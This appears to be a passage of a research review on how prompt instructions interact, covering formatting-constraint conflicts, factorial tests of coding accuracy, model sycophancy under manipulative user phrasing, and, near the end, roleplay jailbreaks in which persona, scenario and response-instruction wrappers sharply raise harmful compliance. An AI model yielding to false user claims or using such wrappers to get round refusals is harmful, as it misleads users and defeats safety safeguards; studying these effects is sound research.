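| Exactly five bullets; an "Assumptions" section | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A closing "Summary:" line; a "Confidence:" line | 100%, 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Exactly three numbered citations; at least two named sources | 90%, 85% | 77% | 5% |
| At most 50 words; a "Reasoning" header | 100%, 100% | 100% | 40% |

The likely cause is often clear. The assumptions section needs at least two items, so a model that writes five bullets and then lists its assumptions as bullets ends up with seven or more. Three bullets and two assumptions would satisfy both rules, but Sonnet never did.

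Sonnet also had 42 synergies, more than its behavioral conflicts. JSON was the main source of conflict in all three models, while the rule requiring named sources was the main source of synergy. Anand and Chattaraj attribute this synergy to required sections, which give the citations a place to go. But the program that checks for named sources was the least accurate of those they audited, and wrongly failed 3 of 15 answers. If it makes fewer mistakes on answers with headed sections, part of the synergy is measurement error.

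### One JSON rule and four failures

Anand and Chattaraj illustrate the conflicts with one answer from GPT-5-mini to a request for advice with eight constraints. The answer met four of them: it was valid JSON, stayed under 50 words, mentioned a year and used the word "therefore". It broke the other four because it lacked the closing "Summary:" line and the "Assumptions" header, its first line was too long, and it contained a capital letter. Anand and Chattaraj attribute all four failures to the choice of JSON.

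Only two of the four failures, the missing summary line and the missing header, necessarily follow from using JSON. JSON allows line breaks between entries, so the first line could have been short, and it allows lowercase field names. Neither of these combinations is on the paper's list of impossible pairs. The list does include all-lowercase text with a "Summary:" line, which contradict each other in any format. Because of these three contradictions, no answer could have met more than six of the eight constraints. GPT-5-mini met four, so two of its four failures were avoidable.

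### How firm the map is

The paper estimates that 12% of pairs (26 of 216) conflict behaviorally, but its 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% (10 to 25 pairs) excludes that estimate. The interval is centered near 8%, so it may come from a stricter significance rule than the count does. A standard interval for 26 out of 216 would be roughly 8% to 17%. Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that the count depends on the rule. They had predicted in advance that at least 15% of pairs would conflict, which holds for Sonnet only if the impossible pairs are included (17.7%).

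The count also depends on the number of answers collected. The measured rates for the ten strongest conflicts are all multiples of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 answers per rate. A rate near 50% would then have a standard error of 11 points, which would leave many moderate conflicts undetected.

Anand and Chattaraj put more weight on the ranking of the pairs, which they consider robust. Between models, the rank correlations of the interactions are 0.23, 0.28 and 0.27. These correlations cover all 231 pairs, including the impossible pairs, which should rank near the bottom for any model. If the same 15 pairs take the lowest ranks in two lists and the other 216 are in random order, the correlation is already about 0.18. On that assumption, agreement on the satisfiable pairs is about 0.06 to 0.12. Noise from small samples lowers correlations, so the true agreement could be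 higher. Still, a conflict map made for one model looks like a poor guide to another. Agreement between advice and maths tasks was better, at 0.44, or about 0.3 after the same adjustment.

### Failures that occur together

Vasileva asked a different question: when an answer fails one constraint, is it more likely to fail another? The phi coefficient (φ) measures this. It is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no outcomes. If a model meets A at rate a, B at rate b and both at rate j, all in the same set of answers, then

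φ = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

A value of 0 means the outcomes are independent. At +1, the two constraints always succeed or fail together, and at −1, exactly one of them succeeds each time.

Vasileva's 36 constraints form 630 pairs, of which 601 appeared together often enough to analyze. The analysis used prompts with at least four constraints, compared only prompts with the same number of constraints, and took the median across models. The average correlation was the 0.067 mentioned earlier, and 54% of pairs had correlations within 0.05 of zero.

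The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. An exact sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, had a φ of 0.50. A model that writes six sentences when both constraints require five fails both. Constraints on the sum of the numbers in an answer and on how many distinct numbers it contains had a φ of 0.49. Pairs that shared a feature had an average absolute φ of 0.113, against 0.058 for other pairs. Grouping the constraints by type, such as lexical or structural, made no significant difference.

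For given loaded rates, a negative φ lowers joint success, because answers that meet one constraint are more likely to fail the other. Vasileva had the sign backwards, expecting pairs that are easier to satisfy together to have a negative φ, and took the near absence of such values (only one pair was below −0.05) as evidence that no helpful pairings exist. The result suggests that few trade-offs between constraints remained in the prompts, but it can't rule out pairs in which one constraint makes the other easier.

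Short prompts also provide little data on each pair. A given pair of constraints appears in about 1% of prompts with four constraints and about 10% of those with twelve, so the estimates rely heavily on long prompts.

### Why both results can be right

Suppose a model meets each of two constraints 95% of the time when it is alone, so the product baseline is 90%. With both in the prompt, 100 answers turn out as follows:

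| | B met | B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A met | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| A failed | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

By Anand and Chattaraj's measure, the interaction is 36 − 90 = −54 points, a severe conflict. But the loaded rates are both 60%, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so φ is zero. Each constraint makes the other much harder to meet, but knowing that an answer fails one doesn't help predict whether it fails the other. The two comparisons can even have opposite signs, as they did for the pharmacy prompt.

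φ can even miss a total conflict. If a model always sacrifices the same constraint, that constraint's outcome never varies and φ is undefined. Vasileva also gave the models 444 prompts that were impossible by design, and some of them produced this pattern. When one rule required digits and another banned them, the models obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and never met the requirement. Which constraint loses can also depend on order. According to *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of contradictory instructions, adding a conflicting constraint makes models less likely to follow the original one, and they are more likely to follow whichever comes later.

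Anand and Chattaraj kept contradictory combinations, whereas Vasileva's generator rejected them. Its 98% rejection rate at twelve constraints could arise even if few pairs conflict. Twelve constraints form 66 pairs, and if each has a 6% chance of being incompatible, 98% of random sets will contain at least one incompatible pair. The same 6% gives rejection rates of 31% for four constraints and 82% for eight, almost exactly the reported rates. In Anand and Chattaraj's set, 15 of 231 pairs (6.5%) are impossible, so the two pools contain about the same share of contradictions.

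Screening can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet still has 26 behavioral conflicts without the impossible pairs. The rest comes partly from the choice of measure and partly from the choice of constraints. Vasileva's final list doesn't include a rule that the whole answer must be JSON, which was the largest source of conflict in the other study.

In both studies, it matters whether two instructions affect the same feature of the response. The five bullets and the assumptions section conflict because both affect the number of list items and nothing ensures that their requirements are compatible. Vasileva's generator prevents such conflicts, for example by rejecting an acrostic that needs five sentences when another rule requires six. Once the requirements are compatible, the two constraints tend to succeed or fail together. Vasileva's conclusion that selecting constraints can't help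 therefore applies only to prompts from which the generator has already removed the known contradictions. An operator writing a prompt by hand has no such filter, and could sensibly start by checking rules that govern the same feature.

### Other ways to score a pair

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, define A as enhancing B if answers that satisfy A satisfy B more than the average answer does, and as interfering with B if they satisfy it less. Because this definition compares answers to the same prompt, it has the same limitation as φ, and the pair in the table above would count as neutral.

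They also describe these influences as inherently asymmetric, but for constraints that an answer either meets or fails, their score for the effect of A on B simplifies to 1 − j/(ab), which is the same in both directions. To tell whether A harms B more than B harms A, a researcher has to compare each constraint's loaded rate with its isolated rate.

Negative correlations do occur in other sets of constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on business writing with up to 20 constraints per prompt. In five of the models, meeting a reading-ease target correlated negatively with using the required keywords, at −0.28 to −0.34. This trade-off is plausible because required keywords can be long or technical.

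For another of their pairs, opening with a set marker and answering in JSON, the correlation was −0.53 for Qwen3 8B and +0.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But both models followed both instructions in more than 99% of answers, and pass-or-fail results with so few failures can't produce a correlation of −0.53. Purpura and colleagues presumably correlated graded scores, so the change in sign is weak evidence that combining the instructions causes failures in one model and prevents them in the other.

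### From pairs to ten or twenty constraints

Pair tests would be most useful to an operator if they predicted how a long prompt will perform. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) come closest to this in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. They distinguish hard conflicts, which are contradictions, from soft conflicts, where two constraints are difficult but possible to satisfy together. They gave 538 queries ten constraints each, removed the hard conflicts they could identify, and made shorter versions with two to eight constraints. For each prompt, they ran Llama-3.3-70B on every pair of constraints separately and counted the answers that failed at least one of the two. A prompt's conflict score is the total number of these failures divided by its number of constraints.

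They then correlated the score with the share of the full prompt's constraints that the model followed after revising its answers.

| Constraints in the prompt | Average conflict score | Correlation with share followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.79 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.63 |
| 6 | 1.17 | −0.46 |
| 8 | 1.59 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 2.03 | −0.37 |

When a prompt has only two constraints, the pair is the whole prompt, so the score mostly measures the same outcome twice. With ten constraints, the correlation is a real prediction, but it accounts for only about 14% of the variation between prompts. Even that may not come from interactions, because the score counts every failure, and one difficult constraint raises it even if it doesn't conflict with any other.

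Elder and colleagues take the rising average score as a sign that longer prompts contain more inherent conflict. The rise comes from the formula. In a prompt with k constraints, each constraint belongs to k − 1 pairs, so the score grows with k − 1 even if the failure rate per pair stays the same. Dividing the scores by k − 1 gives a failure rate of 22% to 24% per pair at every prompt length. Llama-3.3-70B followed about 88% of constraints when it had two, and independent failures at that rate would make 23% of pairs fail. The average pair therefore shows no sign of conflict beyond the ordinary failure rate with two constraints.

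They offer two explanations for the weakening correlation. One is that models struggle with long lists even when no constraints conflict, and the other is that some conflicts involve three or more constraints. Vasileva's compatibility rules include a clear example of the second, an answer that must have exactly 50 words and six sentences, each at least ten words long. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three together would need at least 60 words, so testing them in pairs would not reveal the conflict.

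Results from Anand and Chattaraj also suggest that conflicts between two instructions explain only part of the decline. Of their three models, GPT-5-mini had the fewest significant conflicts but the largest drop in performance. They attribute its collapse to accumulation rather than to more conflicts.

Neither they nor Vasileva tested whether pair interactions help predict the results of particular longer prompts. To settle this, a study would measure isolated rates and pair interactions in prompts with one and two constraints, then check whether they predict those results better than the isolated rates and the number of constraints alone. Anand and Chattaraj's data should be enough for a first attempt, since they cover single constraints, all the pairs and 30 random combinations at each larger size. Combinations of eight or twelve would be more informative than those of twenty, because any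 two sets of twenty drawn from 22 constraints share at least 18. The 15 impossible pairs would need to be analyzed separately, since they lower any model's results and could make the pair interactions look predictive even if the behavioral conflicts did not improve the predictions.

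## Factorial experiments on coding accuracy and deference

A factorial experiment shows whether an instruction has the same effect in a full prompt as in a nearly empty one, because it measures each factor both with and without the others. Counting constraints or testing them in pairs does not show this. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to the statistician Ronald Fisher. He thought that experimenters usually have no grounds for assuming that one factor acts independently of the rest, and that a finding about one factor generalizes better if the experiment also varied the others.

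An instruction's effect can change sign depending on what else is in the prompt. In Jadhav and colleagues' coding experiment, asking GPT-4o-mini for JSON raises the share of problems it solves by 5.5 percentage points when the prompt contains no persona or urgent wording, but lowers it by 2.7 points when averaged over every combination of persona and urgency.

### Format, persona and urgency

Jadhav and colleagues varied three factors, each with three levels. The format was free-form code, JSON or XML tags. The persona factor was no persona, a generic developer or a senior Python expert. The urgency factor was no urgency, moderate urgency (a request for thorough and accurate work) or extreme urgency (a production outage that threatens someone's job). They tested five OpenAI models with all 27 resulting prompts on the 164 Python problems of HumanEval+, a benchmark that runs each program against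 hundreds of tests. Each model answered each problem once per prompt, for a total of 22,140 answers.

Eight of the 27 prompts contain all three kinds of instruction. For each, they calculated the total departure from additivity.

| Model | Accuracy with the plain prompt | Range over 27 prompts | Average departure (points) | Combinations more than 2 points below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
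| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1–84.8% | −7.6 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0–87.8% | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5–90.2% | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8–90.9% | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |

They left the fifth model, o3-mini, out of this analysis because it solved only 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, compared with 77% to 92% with the other prompts. They conclude from the remaining four models that combined instructions harm the GPT-4o family, regardless of model size, and that the GPT-4.1 family resists the effect.

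The largest departure from additivity, −12.2 points, comes from GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. Calculated from the published figures, the model's accuracy with each instruction alone is 79.3% with JSON, 71.3% with the persona and 82.3% with the urgency. The additive baseline for all three together is 85.4%, but the actual accuracy was 73.2%. Adding the effects in log-odds instead gives a baseline of 84.8%, which still leaves a gap of nearly 12 points, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the departure.

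However, 73.2% is almost the same as the model's score with the plain prompt (120 problems solved against 121). The combination cancels the gains from JSON and urgency. Jadhav and colleagues' term "super-additive degradation" is easy to misread as a drop well below the plain-prompt score. Across the eight full combinations, GPT-4o-mini solved 78.4% of problems on average, more than with the plain prompt. Its highest score, 84.8%, came from one of those combinations (XML, expert persona and extreme urgency), and its lowest, 70.1%, came from the generic persona alone.

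### Eight comparisons that share one score

The plain prompt's score counts twice in each total departure, and all eight comparisons use the same score, so if it is one point too low, every departure falls by two points. The "8 of 8" result is therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations.

Averaging the eight departures doesn't help much either. If errors in the scores are independent and each score has a standard error of s, a single departure has a standard error of 2.8s. The average of all eight has a standard error of 2.4s, and about 70% of its variance comes from the plain prompt's score. If that score were too low by 3.8 points, or six to seven problems, the error would produce GPT-4o-mini's whole average departure. For GPT-4o, an error of three or four problems would be enough.

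Errors of that size are plausible with one answer per problem. Four of the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, but *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that even this setting doesn't guarantee identical code. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026) ran 99 coding problems five times on each of 16 models at a slightly more random setting. On average, about 20% of the problems passed in some runs and failed in others.

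The choice of problems adds uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two models that each answer HumanEval's 164 problems once must differ by about 8 points to reach p < 0.05. Two prompts for the same model probably need a smaller gap, since the model tends to solve the same problems with both. But the total departure combines five scores instead of two, which tends to add noise.

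Jadhav and colleagues' significance tests don't show whether the instructions' effects are additive. They used McNemar's test, which compares two prompts by counting the problems that the model solved with only one of them. For GPT-4o-mini, they compared the best single instruction (extreme urgency, 82.9%) with the worst full combination (73.2%) and obtained p = 0.004. Picking the two extremes after seeing the results makes a low p-value more likely. The gap could exist even if all the effects were additive, as long as one of the added instructions lowered accuracy.

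The GPT-4o test has a different problem because it removes one instruction while adding two others. It compares moderate urgency alone with a prompt that has JSON and a generic persona but no urgency. Only one of the reported tests adds instructions to an otherwise unchanged prompt. In that test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 79.3% with JSON alone to 73.2% with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency (p = 0.076). A direct test of the interaction would calculate the total departure for each problem and then resample the problems to see how much the average varies.

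### An interaction between two factors

The published results allow a check that doesn't use the plain prompt's score. Jadhav and colleagues report the average accuracy at each level of each factor. The average for "no persona", for instance, covers nine prompts, and five of their scores are known or can be worked out. Removing those five gives the average of the other four, which combine a format with urgent wording. Repeating this for the other factors fills in the whole table for GPT-4o-mini, with JSON and XML averaged together, as are the two personas and the two levels of urgency.

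| | Neither format nor urgency | Format | Urgency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 73.8% | 80.2% | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| Persona | 70.7% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 78.4% |

The interaction between format and urgency is −10.0 points without a persona and −9.9 points with one. The second figure comes from 18 prompts that don't include the plain one, so chance error in the plain prompt's score can't explain it. The finding that GPT-4o-mini's gains aren't additive is therefore better supported than the shared baseline suggests, although nobody has calculated a confidence interval for it.

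But the interaction involves only two factors. The three-way contrast, which is the difference between the two rows, is about zero. Format with persona and persona with urgency each contribute about +1 point, which together with the −10.0 gives the average departure of −7.6. Someone who had tested every pair of instructions would therefore have predicted the average accuracy of the full combinations almost exactly. For GPT-4o, the same method gives pair effects that sum to −5.4 points and a three-way contrast of +1.2, so the three-way interaction does not lower accuracy there either. These are averages, and three-way effects of opposite sign could cancel out within them. The scores for the individual pairs would show whether this happens.

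Perhaps a format and urgent wording repair the same weakness in the plain prompt. Both low scores are in the table's first column, where the prompt has neither, and adding either one raises accuracy by 6 to 10 points. If urgency already fixes everything that a format would fix, adding a format to an urgent prompt wouldn't produce its usual gain of 6 to 8 points. That would account for most of the 10-point interaction, but not all of it, because accuracy with both is 2 to 4 points lower than with urgency alone.

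Outside scores support the idea that the plain prompt understates the models' coding ability. *ExecRepoBench* (2024) lists HumanEval+ scores of 84.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 86.0% for GPT-4o, which are 11 and 7 points above Jadhav and colleagues' plain-prompt scores. o3-mini solves at least 77% of the problems with any added instruction, so its plain-prompt score of 59.8% probably understates its ability too. One possible cause is the program that extracts code from free-form answers, which may miss some correct solutions. Counting how many plain-prompt failures came from extraction would show whether the interaction reflects the models' reasoning or mostly the test setup.

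Differences in plain scores may also explain the contrast between model families. GPT-4o-mini's plain score is near the bottom of its range over the 27 prompts, while GPT-4.1's is near the top. When a model's plain prompt already works well, each instruction can add little, so the gains from combined instructions have little room to overlap. Jadhav and colleagues believe GPT-4.1 is more stable because it was better trained to follow instructions. That may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the effect of a high plain score.

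They advise using XML rather than JSON because JSON combinations fall further below the additive baseline in GPT-4o-mini (by 10.7 points on average, against 4.6 for XML). In GPT-4o, XML has the larger shortfall (7.3 points, against 1.1 for JSON) but still gives higher accuracy in full combinations (86.0%, against 83.1%). The advice may be sound for these two models, but because of the accuracy itself rather than the size of the interaction. A large shortfall can simply mean that the instructions performed very well when tested alone. The additive baseline for two of GPT-4o's XML combinations is 94.5%, which is higher than any of the five models scored with any prompt.

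### An earlier coding experiment

*The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024) reports a full factorial experiment on five prompt elements: worked examples, an instruction to reason step by step, a developer persona, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and a list of available packages. Three models received all 32 combinations of present and absent elements with 221 tasks from real Python projects, and each model answered three times.

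The effects were small. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 47.1% with step-by-step reasoning alone to 57.5% with the signature and examples. The signature mattered most, probably because it supplies information that the model would otherwise have to guess. Although step-by-step reasoning gave the worst result on its own, combining it with the signature gave slightly higher accuracy than the signature alone. This would mean that the effect of reasoning changed sign, but the change was tiny, and reasoning had no significant average effect in any of the three models. Using all five techniques gave lower accuracy than using the best two.

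Khojah and colleagues also fitted a regression with interaction terms and concluded that combining techniques rarely produced a significant gain or loss. Their experiment therefore offers little support for large hidden interactions in coding prompts. But it didn't vary urgency or output format, the two factors that interacted in GPT-4o-mini, so it isn't a replication of Jadhav and colleagues' result.

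Interactions found in one generation of models may not carry over to the next. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) repeated part of Khojah and colleagues' work using older and newer versions of three model families. In the GPT family, the newer model gained less from structured prompts than the older one and sometimes lost accuracy, while the Qwen models continued to benefit from examples. Because they were interested only in individual effects, Rudyk and colleagues did not cross the techniques, so we can't tell from their results whether the interactions changed too.

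### Manipulative phrasing and deference

Instructions can also change whether a model stands by a correct answer. An and colleagues studied this using 32 prompts in a 2 × 2⁴ design. The system prompt told the model to prioritize either truth or the user's satisfaction. The user's message either included or omitted each of four manipulative styles: demands for obedience, belittling remarks, approval that depends on compliance, and "reality denial" (insisting that the model accept the user's version of the facts).

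This experiment tested six models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, far more than the 164 problems in the coding experiment. Factuality is the share of correct answers. To measure deference, the prompt included a wrong answer that the user claimed was right, and another model judged whether the reply accepted it.

In all six models, a system prompt that put satisfaction first lowered factuality and raised deference, although the rise in deference was not significant for Qwen3-Max. Reality denial was the strongest style overall. In GPT-5 it raised the log-odds of deference by 4.7 on average, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 in the three smaller Qwen models. (The published coefficients are half these sizes because the regression codes absent and present as −1 and +1.) A shift of 4.7 would raise a model's rate of deference from 0.1% to about 10%, or from 10% to 92%, so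 its practical importance depends on the starting rate.

Two features of the measurements may make reality denial look more like manipulation than it is. The style instructs the model to treat the user's claims as correct, so a model that accepts the user's wrong answer is partly following instructions. Replies without a valid option also count as incorrect, so some of the drop in factuality may come from models that didn't choose an answer.

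The experiment does estimate interactions, but only between the system prompt and each style. Some of these are large:

| Model | Effect of reality denial on deference, truth first (log-odds) | Effect with satisfaction first (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +5.2 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.3 | −0.9 |

Reality denial makes Gemini 2.5 Pro give in more often under one system prompt and less often under the other. The two shifts nearly cancel, so the small, non-significant average effect of +0.2 does not show that the model is immune to the style. From a starting rate of 10%, the shifts would lead to about 29% and 4%. An and colleagues describe this as the system prompt dampening the effect of the style, but their coefficients imply a reversal. If the reversal is real, no rescaling can remove it. They report significance for the coefficients but not for the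 separate effect under each system prompt, so the interaction is better established than the negative sign in the last column.

The three smaller Qwen models show no significant interactions for deference, and An and colleagues call their behavior nearly additive. But the same prompts interact for factuality in these models. In Qwen3-14B, reality denial lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.3 when the system prompt puts truth first and by 1.6 when it puts satisfaction first. Whether two instructions interact can therefore depend on which outcome the experimenter measures, even with the scale held fixed.

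An and colleagues fitted a regression with ten terms: an intercept, five average effects, and four interactions between the system prompt and the manipulative styles. A full model of the 32 prompts would have 32 terms, so theirs assumes that the other 22 are zero. These include all six interactions between pairs of styles and every interaction of three or more factors. The researchers ran every combination, so their data could be used to estimate these terms. Until someone estimates them, the experiment can't show whether belittling remarks and demands for obedience together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

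Walwyn and colleagues show that leaving interactions out of a linear regression on a balanced factorial experiment doesn't change the estimated average effects. This doesn't hold exactly for a logistic regression like An and colleagues', so strong interactions between styles could also have distorted the average effects somewhat.

Later work on deference has mostly addressed other questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of stating an opinion on 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. Presenting a wrong answer as a view that the user and the model share cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. The next strongest framing, which attributes the answer to an unnamed expert, cut it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues tested each framing separately, so their results don't show whether a shared opinion that also cites an expert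 would lower accuracy by 45 points or barely more than 29.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) crosses five subject areas, seven kinds of pressure, two levels of stakes and three levels of user openness, for 210 combinations. User openness was the strongest predictor of how severely models deferred. This ranking compares the factors one at a time, so it doesn't show whether a given kind of pressure produces more deference to some users than to others.

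*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, directly tested whether the effect of each kind of pressure depends on the turn setting of the conversation. Its regression includes a term for this interaction and allows some questions to be harder than others. The interaction improved the fit, so the study compares kinds of pressure separately within each turn setting and doesn't report a pooled average, which might describe neither setting.

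## How persona, scenario and answer format jointly change refusal

The three-way contrast was close to zero in the coding experiment, but it can be large for refusal. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) surrounded harmful requests with role-play text made of a persona, a scenario and response instructions. Without a persona, the scenario alone raised harmful compliance by 3 percentage points and the response instructions alone by 19, but the two together raised it by 57, which is 35 points more than the sum of their separate effects. With a persona, their combined effect was 9 points less than the sum, so the three-way contrast is −44 points.

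### Eight versions of each request

The factorial experiment used 257 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, two public collections that researchers use to test refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play wrappers, divided each into the three components, and tested all eight combinations on four open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They classified each answer as a refusal, harmful compliance or other.

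The system message was the same in all eight versions, but not in the larger comparison of plain and fully wrapped requests. In that comparison, refusal fell from between 41% and 99% to at most about 10%. However, the Llama and Qwen models had a system message with the plain request and none with the wrapped one, so both the wrapping and the removal of the system message contributed to the fall in those models.

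These are the factorial results averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

| Components present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Response instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona, scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona, response instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
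| Scenario, response instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Based on tests of each component alone, one would expect the full wrapper to produce 36% harmful compliance, less than half the actual rate. Combinations with similar refusal rates can also differ in harmful compliance. Persona with scenario and scenario with response instructions both leave refusal at about 24%, but harmful compliance is 15 percentage points higher with the second pair because the first produces more answers that neither refuse nor help.

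### Whether a ceiling explains the reversal

Without a persona, the interaction between scenario and response instructions in these three models is 65.8 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9 = +34.0 points. With a persona, it is 80.2 − 50.5 − 50.9 + 17.7 = −3.5 points. The results are more complicated when the same sums are done for refusal and in log-odds. In the refusal rows, a negative interaction means refusal fell by more than the sum of the separate effects.

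| Outcome and scale | Without persona | With persona | Three-way contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, points | +34.0 | −3.5 | −37.5 |
| Harmful compliance, log-odds | +1.29 | −0.19 | −1.48 |
| Refusal, points | −26.9 | +13.8 | +40.7 |
| Refusal, log-odds | −1.08 | −0.50 | +0.58 |

A ceiling accounts for almost 18 points of the 37.5-point change in harmful compliance. With a persona, the additive baseline for the full wrapper is 83.7%, so the interaction could not have exceeded +16.3 points. The log-odds row suggests that the rest needs another explanation. If the interaction had stayed at +1.29 when the persona was added, the full wrapper would have produced harmful compliance in 95% of answers instead of 80%. However, the practical ceiling may be below 100%. With the full wrapper, only 4% of answers were refusals and 15% were "other". If some requests lead to a useless answer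 regardless of the wrapper, harmful compliance can't rise much further, and the log-odds calculation exaggerates the three-way contrast.

For refusal, the interaction does not change sign when measured in log-odds. In percentage points, the additive baseline for the full wrapper is −9.4%, and a refusal rate can't be negative, so any observed rate would have given a positive interaction. In log-odds, the baseline corresponds to a refusal rate of 7.1%, and the observed rate of 4.4% is below it. The two components therefore still lower refusal by more than the sum of their effects when a persona is present, though by a smaller margin than without one. Adding a persona weakens the interaction in all four rows of the table, but whether the sign changes depends on the outcome and the scale.

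These log-odds come from averages over very different conditions. For plain requests, harmful compliance was 0% to 5% on AdvBench and 15% to 35% on HarmBench, depending on the model. Calculating log-odds separately for each model and benchmark could lead to a different conclusion.

Qwen3 makes the reversal look stronger. The averages with and without Qwen3 imply that its interaction is about +38 points without a persona and −26 with one. But the additive baseline for its full wrapper is about 118%, and the actual rate cannot exceed 100%, so at least 18 of those 26 points come from the ceiling. The −9 in the four-model average is therefore partly a ceiling effect in Qwen3.

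All three pairs interact strongly when the third component is absent. The combined effect of persona and scenario exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 27 points, and that of persona and response instructions does so by 21. The components' effects may overlap, since the response instructions also contain some role-play content. The experimenters also split the components from a single text, and each part may work poorly without the rest. Testing components written independently would show how much of the interaction comes from splitting one text.

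### How much the labels matter

For the four-model averages, Chowdhury and colleagues report 95% intervals of +32.9 to +37.0 points without a persona and −11.4 to −6.9 with one. They calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, or recalculating the result on many random resamples of the requests. The intervals are narrow, but this method holds the four models, the four wrappers and the labels fixed, so they give little information about the effect of a fifth wrapper.

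The labels are a larger source of uncertainty. Of the 58,496 judgments, 9,302 were marked uncertain, and 8,001 of those counted as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore calculated the furthest each contrast could move if they relabeled the "other" answers, and then if they relabeled the uncertain ones too. The two contrasts use different prompts, so their worst cases can occur together, and subtracting one contrast's range from the other's gives approximate bounds for the three-way contrast.

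| Contrast (points) | Estimate | "Other" relabeled | "Other" and uncertain relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without persona | +35.0 | +11.4 to +51.8 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| With persona | −9.2 | −41.8 to +12.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |
| Three-way | −44.2 | −93.6 to +1.0 | −140.7 to +63.7 |

These bounds assume that every doubtful label is wrong in the most damaging direction, which is very unlikely. Even so, the positive interaction without a persona is the stronger claim, because it stays positive however the "other" answers are relabeled. Some relabelings would remove the negative interaction with a persona.

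Another problem with the harmful compliance label is that it covers unsafe content nobody requested. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same form. When the counterparts appeared with the scenario and the response instructions, 32% to 43% of the answers still counted as harmful compliance, depending on the model. These figures cover only two of the wrappers and only AdvBench. Some of the harmful compliance in the wrapped prompts may therefore come from the wrapper's own subject matter, which is a reason to give the refusal rates at least as much weight.

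### Where the distinction weakens

Chowdhury and colleagues also traced the effect inside the models. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. They averaged these states separately for the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then subtracted one average from the other. They compared this harmful–benign contrast in wrapped prompts with the contrast in plain ones. A score of 1 means the contrast is about as strong as in the plain prompts, and 0 means none of it remains in the original direction.

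On AdvBench, in the late layers of three models, wrapped prompts still led to different internal states for harmful and harmless requests, but the difference was much weaker where the answer begins. When the wrapper had removed a refusal, the score for this difference was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused despite the wrapper, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Part of this pattern arises because the models process text from left to right, so response instructions that come after the request can't change the states at the request.

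The researchers tested whether the weakening causes the loss of refusal by adding the missing part of the contrast back just before the answer began. Where the wrapper had removed refusal, this brought it to between 71% and 100% in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 with the best settings for each wrapper. In Qwen3, the change ranged from almost none to full restoration. These figures are probably too optimistic because the researchers chose the settings on the same requests they used to measure the effect.

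A second set of edits, this time tested on new requests, reversed the average internal effect of a single component. Without a persona, reversing the scenario's effect reduced harmful compliance in all four models. With a persona, the reduction shrank from 55 to 14 points in Llama and disappeared in Qwen3, but it hardly changed in Gemma (72 and 68 points). The persona therefore affects how well the internal edit works, as well as how much the scenario's text matters.

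The edits also made models refuse harmless requests. Without a persona, reversing the scenario's effect raised refusal of the harmless counterparts from 1% to 89% in Gemma and from under 1% to 34% in Llama. These results are good evidence that the internal states influence refusal, but a model edited this way would be close to useless for ordinary role-play.

### Framing and the choice of actions

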